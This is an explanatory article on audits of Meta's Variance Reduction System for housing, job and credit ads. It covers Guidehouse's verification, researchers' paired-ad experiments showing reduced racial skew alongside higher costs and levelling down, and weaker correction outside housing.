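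The reviewer, Guidehouse, repeated Meta's calculations and also ran tests with artificial data. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) describes these tests and a fault in how Meta sampled eligible audiences. In late 2023, about 10% of the samples contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested, but Guidehouse calculated that this could not have changed the verdict. In its October report, Guidehouse noted that the results depend on how certain Meta must be before it assigns someone to a racial group, but considered Meta's 50% cut-off reasonable.

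However, Guidehouse worked with totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, had limited ways to check the underlying counts, and received no information about costs.

### The same ads with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues ran real ads instead. Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the housing label, so they used other kinds of ads and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch on the VRS. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Without the VRS, the researchers expected the hair product ad to skew strongly towards Black women and the golf ad strongly towards white men.

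The researchers built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, each with 7,500 Black men, 7,500 Black women, 7,500 white men and 7,500 white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so they included only Black people from some parts of the state and only white people from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. Each copy of an ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and averaged about 1,500 impressions. They repeated each test on three audiences, which gave 18 pairs of ads for race and 18 for gender.

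Without the VRS, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the racial variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was little gender variance to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS. This favours the VRS, because its ads are compared with their own average. But a second estimate, based on how many people from each group Meta had matched to real accounts, gave almost the same figures (43% Black instead of 42%, for example). The researchers also sent the two copies of each ad to different people, to stop the copies competing with each other. Competition from other ads may therefore explain some of the difference within a pair, but it is unlikely to explain a reduction in race variance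 that appeared in all 18 pairs.

The test therefore supports the official reports on the main point. The VRS reduces variance as the settlement defines it, even for ads unrelated to housing.

### When the gap closes but fewer people see the ad

The correction made ads reach fewer people for the same money, an effect the official reports did not measure. Across the 36 pairs, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same result, since reaching 9.8% fewer people with a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

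The settlement allows this because its variance measure is based on impressions rather than people. Suppose an employer spends $20 on a job ad, and men and women should each get half of the impressions. The table shows the ad without a correction and two ways of reducing its variance to zero.

| | No correction | Repeated displays | Fewer displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions, men | 600 | 500 | 400 |
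| Impressions, women | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Variance | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Men reached | 600 | 450 | 400 |
| Women reached | 400 | 350 | 400 |
| People reached | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Cost per 1,000 people reached | $20 | $25 | $25 |

If the software shows the ad more than once to some people, women get 100 more impressions, but 50 fewer women see it. If it shows the ad fewer times, 200 fewer men see it and no additional women do. Researchers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

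Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by people reached. This would reveal the repeated displays, since men would be 56% of the people reached and the variance would be about 6%, but not the second case, because the numbers of men and women are equal. To prevent levelling down, they suggest that Meta also require that the VRS not reduce the number of impressions.

They found signs of levelling down in their own ads. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups lost exposure when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. This breakdown comes from a single ad, which was not for housing or employment, so it shows that levelling down can happen but not how common it is.

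Another weakness is that the targets count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 American political ads to calculate what share of impressions that 19% could represent, assuming housing ads vary in size similarly. The share would be 19% if the ads were chosen at random, but 79% if they were the largest. Meta could meet the target by correcting only the smaller advertisers' ads.

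There is no evidence that Meta did so. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* stated that the VRS would run on all housing ads. Coverage was also slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300, but a campaign of 1,000 impressions is still small. Guidehouse could settle this by reporting coverage separately for small and large campaigns, because Meta gives it the number of impressions for each ad.

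### Splitting the budget instead

Fairer ad delivery may be possible without higher costs. Imana and colleagues tried dividing each $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

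The method gives each group its own budget, so an ad that is popular with men can't use up the money for reaching women. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, though, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers present the method as evidence that Meta could do better, not as a finished replacement.

Few advertisers could split their budgets this way themselves. Most don't know the race of the people they target, and each added attribute multiplies the number of campaigns they would need. Meta also bars advertisers from targeting US housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS.

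### Job and credit ads

Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads on 9 January 2023. On 26 October 2023, Austin, a Meta vice president, announced that the VRS now also covered US job and credit ads and would cover housing and job ads in Canada by the end of the month. Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the US extension was voluntary. The settlement's targets and Guidehouse's checks applied only to housing.

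To test the extension, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with an employment label or a credit label. The table gives the range across three audiences for each label. The variance is the difference from the estimated eligible share of 42%.

| Label on the ad | Share shown to Black people | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
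| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The correction almost eliminated the skew under the housing label but left most of it under the job and credit labels. The ad was the same and the audiences were built in the same way, so a change in the population probably doesn't explain the difference. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta applies more lenient standards where the settlement doesn't bind it. They can't confirm this from outside, because Meta has not published its targets for job and credit ads.

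The evidence is also limited to one hair product ad and to race, so it doesn't show how real job ads reach men and women. Meta's software might treat an ad differently if its content doesn't match its label, but the mismatch didn't prevent the correction when the ad was labeled as housing. The results still show that meeting the housing targets is not evidence of fair delivery for job ads.

Education is another gap. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center sued Meta, alleging that its system steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The allegations are unproven, but a Washington, D.C. court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025 (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed*,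 2025). In the experiments, the housing label brought the racial variance of both university ads below 10%, so the VRS can work on education ads if Meta applies it at full strength.

### After the settlement's term

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with the court's oversight and Meta's duty to run the VRS and report on it. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. As of July 2026, the latest update on Meta's page about the VRS was from December 2023. Neither page shows whether Meta has kept the correction running at the same strength.

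Outsiders can repeat the housing test without Meta's help to find out whether the correction has outlasted the legal duty to provide it. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, with a budget of $40 for each pair of ads.
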